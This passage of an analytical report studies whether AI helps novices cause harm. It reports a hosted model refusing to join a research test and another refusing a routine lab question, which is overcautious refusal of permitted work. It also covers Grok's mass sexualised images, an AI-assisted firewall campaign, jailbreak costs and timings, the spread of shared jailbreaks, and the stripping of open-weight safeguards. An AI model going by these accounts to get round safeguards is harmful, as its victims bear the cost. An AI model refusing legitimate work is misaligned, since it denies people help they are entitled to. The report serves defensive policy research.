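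The agents' failure on RFdiffusion3 is not very reassuring either. The tool's own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same 12-hour limit, so the agents may have failed because they had too little computing time. Someone with more of it might get further.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues wrote in their October abstract that rebuilding tools could "invalidate" managed access, but in a later version they wrote "weaken", which fits the results better. Withholding a simple tool's code gives little protection if its method and training data are available, but managed access may still delay people who want a complex tool.

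Keeping the training data private too may protect a tool for longer. The agents in the test received their tools ready to use. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware, whereas its training data took decades and about $12 billion to produce. They think data may also be a strong bottleneck for harmful tools, but they are unsure because some narrow abilities might need very little data.

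Refusals by coding agents could also slow people down, but a refusal by one hosted model would not stop someone who could run Kimi K3 or Qwen. Claude Fable 5 refused when Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include it in the test, while those two open-weight agents attempted all three tools and matched the original on the closed one.

Novices would probably not be the first to benefit. The researchers chose the tools, supplied the data, and gave the agents a way to measure their progress. A novice would have to know which tool was worth copying and whether the copy was any good. A scientist who had applied for access and been refused would be much more likely to know both.

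## What happened when image editing and hacking tools became easier to use?

No published experiment has given novices an easier version of a harmful tool and measured the damage, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. But two cases from early 2026 can serve as rough natural experiments, in which researchers compare what people did before and after an outside event. In the first, the social media platform X made it easier to alter other people's photographs with the chatbot Grok. In the second, someone with limited skill used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic between a private network and the internet.

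AI seems to have increased the amount of harm from image editing and hacking much more than it extended what was possible. But usability was not the only thing that changed in either case. Both kinds of harm also take place entirely on computers, so they are a poor guide to biological harm.

### Counting Grok's images

xAI, the company that makes Grok, also owns X, where Grok has a public account. Users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and the account would post the result for everyone to see. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature for editing images with one click. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and, in some cases, children.

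The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days and used an AI tool to label them. The tool labelled 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all the images gives about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 across all the images.

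With a random sample of 20,000, chance alone would put the main figure off by only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children depends on 101 images, so it is proportionally less certain, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Both ranges assume that the labels were right.

CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more than its sampling for interpreting the estimate of three million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual pose or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. CCDH did not look at what users had asked for, so the total may include images of invented people and users' edits of their own pictures. The total is therefore not the number of photographs that Grok altered without the subject's consent.

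Other researchers used different definitions and dates. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes a New York Times count that covered only images of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports on a sample that the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics collected. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted a single day's images for a Bloomberg report, which Malaysia's The Star published as *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

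| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% sexualised |
| New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | All found in that time | About 6,700 an hour sexually suggestive or undressed |

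CCDH's estimate works out at about 270,000 sexualised images a day, the New York Times's at about 200,000 and Oh's at about 160,000. These differences hardly matter for judging what made the surge possible.

The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour, according to Oh. The report does not make clear whether that was for each site or for all five together. Grok produced 17 times as many as the five combined if it was for each site, and 85 times as many if it was for all five. The counts for Grok and the websites leave out images that people made with private apps and never posted, so Grok's share of all such abuse was probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

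### Why did the numbers rise so fast?

A jump in capability can't explain the surge. People had made sexual deepfakes for years. Grok had been removing women's clothes in images on X since at least May 2025, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that requests to undress people grew throughout December. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* treats the episode as an existing form of abuse that had reached a much larger audience.

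The timing of the increase fits Musk's posts better than the launch of the one-click feature. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day, 14 times as many. The feature was available for the last two days of the earlier period. Even if Grok had made all 311,762 images in those two days, the daily rate after Musk's posts would still have been three times as high.

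That doesn't rule out the feature as a cause. People take time to discover a new button, and Musk's posts advertised what Grok could do. The counts cover only images that Grok's own account posted, so they would miss any that users made with the button and kept or posted themselves. X's audience was also growing, and its head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. Publicity and ease of use probably reinforced each other, because a curious reader could try the feature within seconds of hearing about it.

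Price mattered too. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that X had introduced free image generation with daily limits, which meant that someone who would never pay for an undressing app could try Grok.

Grok's altered pictures also had an audience. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in nearly all of these, a user was calling on Grok under another person's post. The altered picture then appeared where the woman in the original and her followers would see it. A private app can produce the same picture, but the user has to take a further step to humiliate her with it. One victim told Bloomberg that asking Grok not to alter her photos and trying to block it had both failed.

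Weak refusals may have mattered most. AI Forensics stresses that users did not need to get round any safeguard. In January, Reuters journalists requested sexualised pictures of themselves and one another from Grok and three rivals, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The rivals refused every time, as the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports. Those chatbots were also easy to use and had enormous audiences, but nobody reported that they produced such images on a comparable scale, so an easy interface was not enough. However, the rivals did not automatically post their pictures under strangers' photographs, so they differed from Grok in who would see the pictures as well as in what they refused.

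In the chain of four conditions, *c* had been high for months, and the other three were all close to 1: *s* because the service allowed almost anything, *e* because users could ask in a few plain words, and *x* because the account published the result for them. If the service had refused requests as its rivals did, *s* would have been lower for everyone, no matter how convenient the button was.

### What the January limits achieved

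X restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. Users with verified accounts had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. Conger and colleagues say the number of images fell significantly but give no figure. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%.

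The mix of images also changed, which a price alone would not necessarily cause. About half the images in AI Forensics' first sample showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. X did not announce its second limit, on revealing pictures of real people, until 14 January. AI Forensics concludes that X had already put some safeguards in place. Subscribers may instead have been more cautious, since paying makes a user easier to identify. The German broadcaster DW reports that xAI gave this as its reason for the restriction. The size of the drop makes a change in the safeguards seem more likely, but the two effects overlap and the published figures can't separate them.

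The second limit applied to everyone, including subscribers. X also said it would block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures were illegal. After that, Grok's public account ignored most requests for pictures of people in bikinis, though it still produced ones in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

Neither limit covered Grok's separate app and website at first. The Reuters journalists tested the chatbot directly just after the second announcement, and it produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 requests. In many of these cases, they had told it that the person was vulnerable or had not consented. About two weeks later, it complied with 29 of 43 requests. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance.

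The same company offered similar image editing through two routes and restricted one of them. Abuse on that route fell within days, while the capability remained available on the other. This is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison, but nobody has published a count of the pictures people made privately before and after the limits, so it is impossible to tell how many users gave up and how many switched to the other route.

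Even if many users moved, the limits probably reduced the harm, because victims no longer found altered pictures under their own posts. But AI Forensics reports that images on Grok's own site were far more explicit than those on X, and users could still share them elsewhere. The limits came too late for people already affected. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

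A European Union ban on AI undressing tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed the new rule or only needed to enforce its existing ones. The European Commission has been investigating X since January and may eventually answer that question.

### Did AI give the firewall attacker ability or scale?

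*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses Grok as an example of a product that enables harm "out of the box", in contrast to tools that specialists must first adapt. The firewall attack was somewhere in between, because the attacker used ordinary commercial AI services but had to run the operation for more than five weeks.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money, with low-to-medium technical skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. They took advantage of weak passwords and the lack of a second login check, and Amazon's investigators saw no sign that they had exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software.

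The attacker used at least two AI services to plan the work, write software and keep records. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said this would previously have required "substantial resources and technical expertise", according to CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. AI may have mainly replaced resources, which would have let the attacker work at a larger scale, or it may have replaced expertise, which would have let them do things they lacked the skill to do.

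AWS itself favours the explanation that AI increased the scale of the attacks. The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and their own notes record repeated failures. They abandoned well-defended networks for easier ones. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled to adapt them when a network differed from the plan, much as novices in the medical and laboratory trials struggled to use good advice.

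But AI may also have given this attacker some ability. They had enough software, in several programming languages, that it would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers, and they took complete sets of passwords from some of the networks they entered. AWS thinks they could run standard hacking tools themselves but struggled to develop their own. Much of what they did was therefore new to them, but skilled criminals had been doing it for years, and there is no sign that AI extended what the most skilled attackers can do.

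The figure of 600 doesn't settle the matter, because AWS does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried. The success rate would be one in ten if they tried 6,000, but one in 10,000 if they tried 6 million, in which case persistence explains nearly everything. Some of the 600 firewalls belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer than 600 victims. Nobody knows how far the attacker would have got without AI. Risk modellers distinguish three kinds of uplift for attackers, which are more attacks, a higher chance that each attack works, and success against better defended victims. The case is good evidence of the first, leaves the second open, and is no evidence of the third.

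If easy targets are common, attackers can do plenty of damage just by attacking more of them. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, argues that easy targets have long outnumbered the criminals available to attack them. The attackers in the 2016 Uber breach had more than 100,000 working logins but, mainly for lack of time, used almost none of them before the police caught them. An AI service that saves a mediocre attacker time can therefore lead to many new victims, even if it teaches the attacker nothing difficult.

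### Other attackers with little skill

A case from June 2026 goes further, because AI agents seem to have done most of the hacking. In *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a beginner used the two coding agents to breach 14 companies, though the beginner also left serious gaps in their own work. In the chatbot trials, vague requests greatly hurt novices' results, so this case suggests that agents can make up for some of the skill that a chatbot requires. But it is only one case, and beginners whose vague requests failed would not have made the news.

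Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected prompt logs that many attackers had left on their computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports that the models' safeguards seldom stopped the attackers, and that what they achieved depended largely on the skill they started with. Unskilled users got malicious programs that worked but did little, and could not improve them much, while skilled users built far more sophisticated ones. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so the most careful attackers are probably missing, which if anything makes the gap between skilled and unskilled users more striking.

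Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical that AI helps novices. They collected nearly 98,000 discussion threads from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, read more than 3,000 closely, and found little evidence that AI was helping people overcome a lack of skill. Beginners found AI coding tools less useful than scripts that other criminals had written and shared. AI was more useful to people who could already program, and to those running automated schemes such as social media bots and romance scams.

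How easy the earlier tools were to use explains much of this. For years, criminals have sold attacks as a service, with customer support, so a beginner could buy one without understanding it. Cybercrime was already fairly easy for novices before language models arrived, which left AI less room to help them. In the Grok case, the earlier undressing sites were also easy to use, but most people on X had never visited one.

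The forum study is hard to reconcile with the intrusions of 2026, but several things could explain the difference. Coding agents improved a great deal between the two, and most of the threads that Hughes and colleagues read closely date from before 2026. They later extended their collection to July 2026, for a total of about 175,000 threads, but read only 575 of them closely. People who get help from an agent may also have less reason to ask on a forum. But Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. That warning applies to Amazon's report too, because Amazon sells security services, although the attacker's own notes make the report more convincing than most.

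*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list, had collected 289 reported attacks involving AI by 17 November 2026. Of these, 27 dated from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. In 197 of the 289, it only assisted a human. The list counts published reports, and journalists now look for such stories, so the real growth may be slower. The list also doesn't sort attackers by skill.

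Other reports from autumn 2026 describe greater scale. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers a Google report in which criminals and governments both use AI to automate attacks. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a hacker who used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50. That is good evidence of how cheap attacks have become, but the low price does not show that the hacker was a novice.

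### Why biology may be different

In both main cases, software could do much of the work that *x* measures. Grok made the picture and published it. The firewall attacker had more to do, but could do it all on a computer. At Active Site, by contrast, few novices finished the core tasks, even with the equipment and materials supplied. Someone working alone would first have to get these, often from suppliers who can refuse to sell them.

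Automated repetition also helps hackers more than it helps novices in a laboratory. Suppose each attempt has one chance in a thousand of success. An attacker who automatically tries 100,000 firewalls can expect about 100 successes, while a novice who manages ten attempts at a laboratory task has only about a 1% chance of succeeding even once. The attacker can add thousands of attempts with almost no extra money or effort, but each laboratory attempt takes days and uses up materials. The slow pace also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. A login fails immediately, but a contaminated dish of cells may take days to look wrong, and a novice may still not know why.

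Some biological work does resemble hacking. Choosing a tool, designing a protein and planning an experiment all happen on a computer, and agents can easily repeat them. Easier tools could quickly increase the number of people who complete these stages, as they increased the number who could edit images. Most would then face the same difficulties at the bench as the novices at Active Site, unless they could pay someone else to do the work.

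The biggest reason for caution in applying this evidence to biological weapons is that the harm is distributed differently. On X, the total harm came from millions of separate acts, so a control that discouraged most users could prevent most of it. Users without verified accounts had made 78% of the images, and a subscription fee was enough to remove those users. With biological weapons, the main fear is a single attack that kills many people. A fee or an awkward interface might deter thousands of idly curious users without changing that risk much, because nearly all of them would have failed in the laboratory anyway. The control would reduce the risk substantially only if it stopped the few who could have succeeded.

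Digital controls are also easier to correct than biological ones. Outsiders could count Grok's images each day, and within two weeks X had changed its rules twice. After a break-in, a company can add a second login check in an afternoon, but nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly. Developers can reasonably learn from some failures when the victim can contain the intrusion, but they would have to get a biological control right the first time.

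## Do the safeguards on hosted models stop novices?

UK AISI has worked with leading AI companies to test their safeguards, and has found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer many different harmful requests. But AISI's testers are experts, and a safeguard that an expert can defeat in a day may still stop a novice.

Safeguards on the best-defended models probably stop most novices who want help with biological weapons and must find a bypass themselves. Safeguards do much less on other models and other subjects, and they can fail for everyone once someone shares a bypass that works. The danger then depends on how quickly the provider fixes the weakness and whether a novice can use the answers.

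### Four layers of protection

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes how a hypothetical developer might protect a hosted model:

- The developer trains the model to refuse requests that could help someone cause large-scale harm.
- A filter checks each question and blocks harmful ones. Another filter reads the question and answer together before the user sees the answer.
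- The developer records blocked requests, suspends accounts that keep making them, and bans users who carry on after a warning. Staff report the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open a new account.
- The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and filters every 24 hours to resist the ones it knows about.

AI companies use similar layers in practice. Anthropic's risk report lists real-time filters, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. OpenAI set up a programme for selected researchers to submit universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5*.

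When Claude Fable 5's filters detect hacking work, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. This restricts capability only for the requests that the filters catch, so someone who wants help with an ordinary program still gets the stronger model.

Refusals and filters alone may not hold back a persistent user. Suppose each harmful request has a 2% chance of getting through, independently of the others. Someone who makes 100 requests has an 87% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account after five requests, the chance falls to about 10%. Real requests are not independent, because a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again, but bans still matter most against people who keep trying.

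### Ten minutes or seven hours

AISI measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, it tested the biological misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found.

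Much of the difference arose because the expert had to invent a new method to break the later model. The earlier model still had a publicly known weakness, so a novice who came across the same information might have broken it quickly too. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a method like the one the later model required.

AISI reports no timings for novices, so any estimate of how much longer they would take is a guess. Participants in the Active Site trial could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory. A seven-hour search is less than 5% of that and would hardly deter anyone able to do the laboratory work. If a novice needed ten times as long, the search would take 70 hours, nearly half the laboratory time, and many would presumably give up.

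Two models are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found much more limited progress elsewhere. AISI's Xander Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that testers needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies often build extra filters for a single subject, which leaves the others less protected. Subjects with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block. Hacking is difficult to block because security staff need much of the same help as criminals. In prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers, safeguards seldom stopped them. AISI also found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak, even within a well-defended subject.

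More capable models are not much harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The attacks covered many kinds of harm, so this result isn't specific to biology. According to AISI, resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If so, a company can make its model much harder to misuse without making it less capable, but a more capable model won't automatically have better safeguards.

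### The cost of breaking four models in 2026

More recent figures show an even wider gap between companies. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models, covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks among other harms. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

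FAR.AI needed $58 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked across every subject tested, and $24 to find one for hacking alone. Finding a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the same methods would cost more than $14,000.

It is hard to tell from these figures what a novice could do. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and found the components of some successful jailbreaks on public forums. But the attacker in its estimates has FAR.AI's own toolkit, which a novice would have to build or obtain. A novice might have the $14,000, though, since *An Example Safety Case* defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and says that people with real expertise would probably find many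 more jailbreaks.

The lowest figure may matter most, because a user refused by one model can try another. In RAND's tests, for example, two of the strongest models mostly refused the viral protein work, but a user could have given it to other models. FAR.AI argues that everyone's safety depends heavily on the most weakly defended frontier models. This is true only if those models are good enough for the task. If only the best-defended model can do the task, its safeguards still protect against people who have no other way to do it.

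FAR.AI also says that defences already exist for every type of weakness it found. The companies with weak safeguards could therefore copy the stronger ones. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard based on measures that some developers already use.

### Did the novices in the biology study meet any safeguards?

Zhang and colleagues are much more pessimistic about safeguards. They report that 89.6% of the novices who used models had little difficulty getting dual-use information, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, and conclude that current safeguards barely reduce such misuse.

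The 89.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants wrote notes after each task, and an AI model searched the notes for signs that they had struggled with safeguards. It found such signs for 10.4% of participants. The other 89.6% includes people who got past a safeguard easily, people who never met one, and people who had trouble but didn't mention it. The instructions for the notes didn't ask about safeguards, although they did ask for times when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating.

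The labels are also questionable. The AI model recorded refusals by language models for 24.7% of participants who worked with a language model, but also for 22.1% of those who worked without one. The published percentages for model users all fit a total of 77, but the whole study had only 57 participants, so Zhang and colleagues may have counted some people more than once.

Some of the models had safeguards. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models without a human user on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. But participants could switch to a different model whenever one refused. They also reached most of the models through a research platform, so they probably did not risk losing their own accounts. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which had stricter protections than Anthropic's earlier models.

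Safeguards also probably should not have blocked most of the questions, since many were about ordinary problems in biology. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse test without refusing. They point out that the questions in such tests mostly don't break the companies' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the models available to Zhang and colleagues' participants.

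So the study suggests that safeguards are meant to block only a small part of what helps a novice. It is weak evidence that they fail to block that part. Models greatly improved the novices' scores on virology troubleshooting, and a safeguard that targets only clearly dangerous requests would leave much of that improvement in place. A stricter filter could remove more of it, but would also block students and scientists who ask the same questions.

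Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter people better than refusals do. A determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, whereas one who is misled wastes time on the wrong answer. The study did not compare the two approaches. A serious drawback is that filters make mistakes, so a wrongly flagged scientist would get false information with no warning.

### One person's discovery can help everyone

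The biggest weakness of relying on users' lack of skill is that one skilled person can share a jailbreak with novices. Inventing a jailbreak may take an expert many hours, but a novice can often use it straight away. *An Example Safety Case* includes this ease of use in its definition of a universal jailbreak, which a computer can apply automatically or a person can apply with trivial effort.

Suppose 1,000 novices want harmful help from a model, and ten of them could find a way past its safeguards. The safeguards stop the other 990 if everyone works alone, but may stop nobody if one of the ten publishes the method. In the chain of four conditions, *s* then rises for all 1,000 people, even though 990 of them have learned nothing about safeguards.

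The average time novices take to find a jailbreak would therefore be misleading. The time taken by the most skilled person willing to share or sell one matters more. In AISI's 10-minute result, for example, the expert used a weakness that someone else had already made public. Anthropic's risk report has a separate section on the threat from publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks.

### Repairs and bans

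Hosted providers can counter this effectively by repairing the model after a jailbreak becomes public. If 50 new people try a published jailbreak each day, 50 will have tried it by the time a provider fixes it in one day, compared with 1,500 if the fix takes 30 days. Publication also helps providers find the jailbreak, because their staff can read the same forums as novices.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly works best against long projects. *An Example Safety Case* counts something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. Someone who needs advice throughout that time gets little from a jailbreak that works for a day, and would have to find a new one each time the provider fixed the last. But a day is long enough for someone who wants a single sexual image of a classmate. Fixing a jailbreak also doesn't remove answers that people have already saved.

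A provider can only fix jailbreaks it knows about, and people who sell them or share them privately have good reason to keep them secret. In *An Example Safety Case*, the hypothetical developer therefore keeps a team looking for new weaknesses after release. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay. It aims to act a month before its estimate of the risk would reach the limit, and in an extreme case it restricts access to the model. The paper calls the one-month margin arbitrary, and it assumes that 24-hour repairs are possible rather than measuring what any company does.

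Bans increase the time it takes to find a jailbreak. In the safety case, one group of testers works without interruption, and a time penalty is added for each ban they would have received. A different group measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a search takes seven hours and would have led to six bans, each adding five hours, the total is 37 hours. A test that ignores bans could make safeguards look much weaker than they are. Each novice who uses a shared jailbreak also still risks losing their own account.

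AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models are worthwhile even if they don't last forever, because they can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. Governments and companies can use this "adaptation buffer" to prepare. The buffer shrinks as other developers catch up, especially if they release models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

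### Is a jailbroken answer any use?

Most of these tests stop once the model complies. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. A model that tells a beginner to repair a car's brakes by replacing the worn parts has complied, but the beginner still can't repair the brakes.

In *Speak Easy*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how useful a harmful answer would be to an ordinary person. They took ten harmful answers and had GPT-4 write 16 versions of each, varying whether they were actionable (giving clear steps), informative (giving relevant detail), coherent and concise. Twenty people then rated how harmful each version was. Informativeness affected their ratings most, followed by actionability, while coherence and conciseness hardly mattered.

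From this they built HarmScore, which gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer as

HarmScore = √(actionability × informativeness),

with both qualities on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the score multiplies them, an answer has to do reasonably well on both. One with 0.9 for actionability and 0.1 for informativeness gets 0.3, although its average is 0.5. Compliance and HarmScore can also disagree about which requests are the most worrying. On one set of harmful requests, the models complied often but had comparatively low HarmScores, and on a set of medical requests it was the other way round.

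To check HarmScore, 27 graduate students judged whether 360 answers were harmful. HarmScore's correlation with their judgements was 0.726, almost the same as the 0.723 for a simpler method in which GPT-4o judged whether the attack had succeeded. HarmScore did better on requests for practical instructions, such as those about chemicals (0.881 against 0.864). It did worse on misinformation (0.424 against 0.501) and cybercrime (0.761 against 0.870), where people often want an article or a program rather than instructions.

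HarmScore measures what matters for novices better than compliance does, but it doesn't check whether an answer is correct. The wrong DNA sequences that misled participants at Active Site could have scored well because they came with clear steps and plenty of detail. AISI says its universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, but a less reliable jailbreak might produce several conflicting answers. A novice might not know which to trust, as users in the Oxford medical trial struggled to choose between a chatbot's suggestions.

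The raters also only read the answers and did not try to follow them. A better test would give novices a difficult but harmless project that a model's safeguards were set to treat as forbidden. Researchers would randomly assign novices to the model with or without safeguards and compare what they produced. A third group could get the safeguarded model and a working jailbreak, while the provider fixed weaknesses and banned accounts as usual. If that group did as well as the novices without safeguards, fixes and bans would be too slow to counter shared jailbreaks. If it did little better than the novices who had to find their own jailbreaks, hosted safeguards could protect against most novices even though experts can always break them.

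## What can still be controlled once a model's weights are public?

Bans and quick fixes work only while the provider runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer never sees what they ask it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards when someone finds a weakness, control who has access and withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off two hosted models for all its customers, which nobody could do to a model people have already downloaded.

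A released model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but people who have the weights can often undo this training cheaply. They can often remove separate filters too, though AISI says the effort this takes varies and isn't always clear. Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. In the chain of four conditions, *s* is then close to 1 for anyone who can run the model.

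A developer therefore has to find any danger before release. More than 100 researchers have endorsed testing open-weight biological models in advance, but Righetti and colleagues report that fewer than 2.5% of releases have been tested this way.

### Can a novice run an open-weight model?

The largest open-weight models are far too big for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has.

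Few people need to run an open-weight model themselves, though. Hosting services run the models and sell access, so the user needs only an account and a little money. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how two researchers used such a service to put a routine laboratory question to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but all four open-weight models answered. One of the researchers, an expert on the subject, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. DeepSeek's answer took under four minutes and cost five cents. This is anecdotal evidence from one question, and the researchers knew what to ask, but they didn't need powerful hardware or much money.

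Price is not much of a barrier for longer work either. AISI tested models on simulated attacks that could use up to 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

People who want to avoid hosting services, perhaps because a service can keep records, can run a smaller model at home. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the capabilities of frontier models within a year.

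Setting up the software is still a nuisance, but ready-made apps can hide it from users, and coding agents can do much of it. In the weekend experiment by Righetti and colleagues, the agent downloaded the code, prepared the data and ran the training. The human, an AI engineer, still had to choose a rented computer and picked one with too little disk space. They knew what had gone wrong and started again on another. A complete novice might have given up or asked the agent for help.

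### Who can still intervene?

Once the weights are public, control passes from the developer to the companies that help people find and run the model. Model libraries, the websites where developers publish weights, can remove a model or a version that someone has altered for a harmful purpose. People can still share existing copies, so removal would hardly hinder a skilled user who knows where else to look, but a novice who relies on the first search result might never find another copy.

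Hosting services have more power, because they run the model and can control its use much as the original developer could have. But many services can offer the same open-weight model, so a user banned from one can move to another. App stores can remove an app that packages a model for abuse, such as one that undresses people in photographs. Removal would mostly affect people who can't use the model without the app, though the app's makers could still offer the same tool on a website.

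X's limits on Grok give some reason to think that blocking the easiest route reduces casual abuse. But Grok is a hosted model, so one company controlled both the public account and the separate app. With open weights, several companies would have to impose limits, and a few that refused could serve everyone the others turned away. Even then, the limits might stop most people who act on impulse, though not someone with a long-term plan.

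Providers of coding agents could also exercise some control. In the weekend experiment, Claude Code never refused to help or asked about the purpose of the work. Righetti and colleagues want developers to train agents to recognise harmful changes to biological models, but this would be difficult because harmless retraining looks much the same. A user who was refused could also switch to an open-weight agent.

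Developers can also delay releasing the weights, since a release can't be undone. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot began selling access to the model through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. The company had control of the model for those 12 days. A longer API-only period would let a developer see how people misuse a model before deciding whether to publish its weights.

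### How far behind are open-weight models?

Withholding the weights of a dangerous model gives protection only until somebody publishes an equally capable one. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares scores on a broad index of ability, and Epoch AI does the same with its own index. AISI looks only at hacking, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also written for Epoch AI.

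| Source | Date | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

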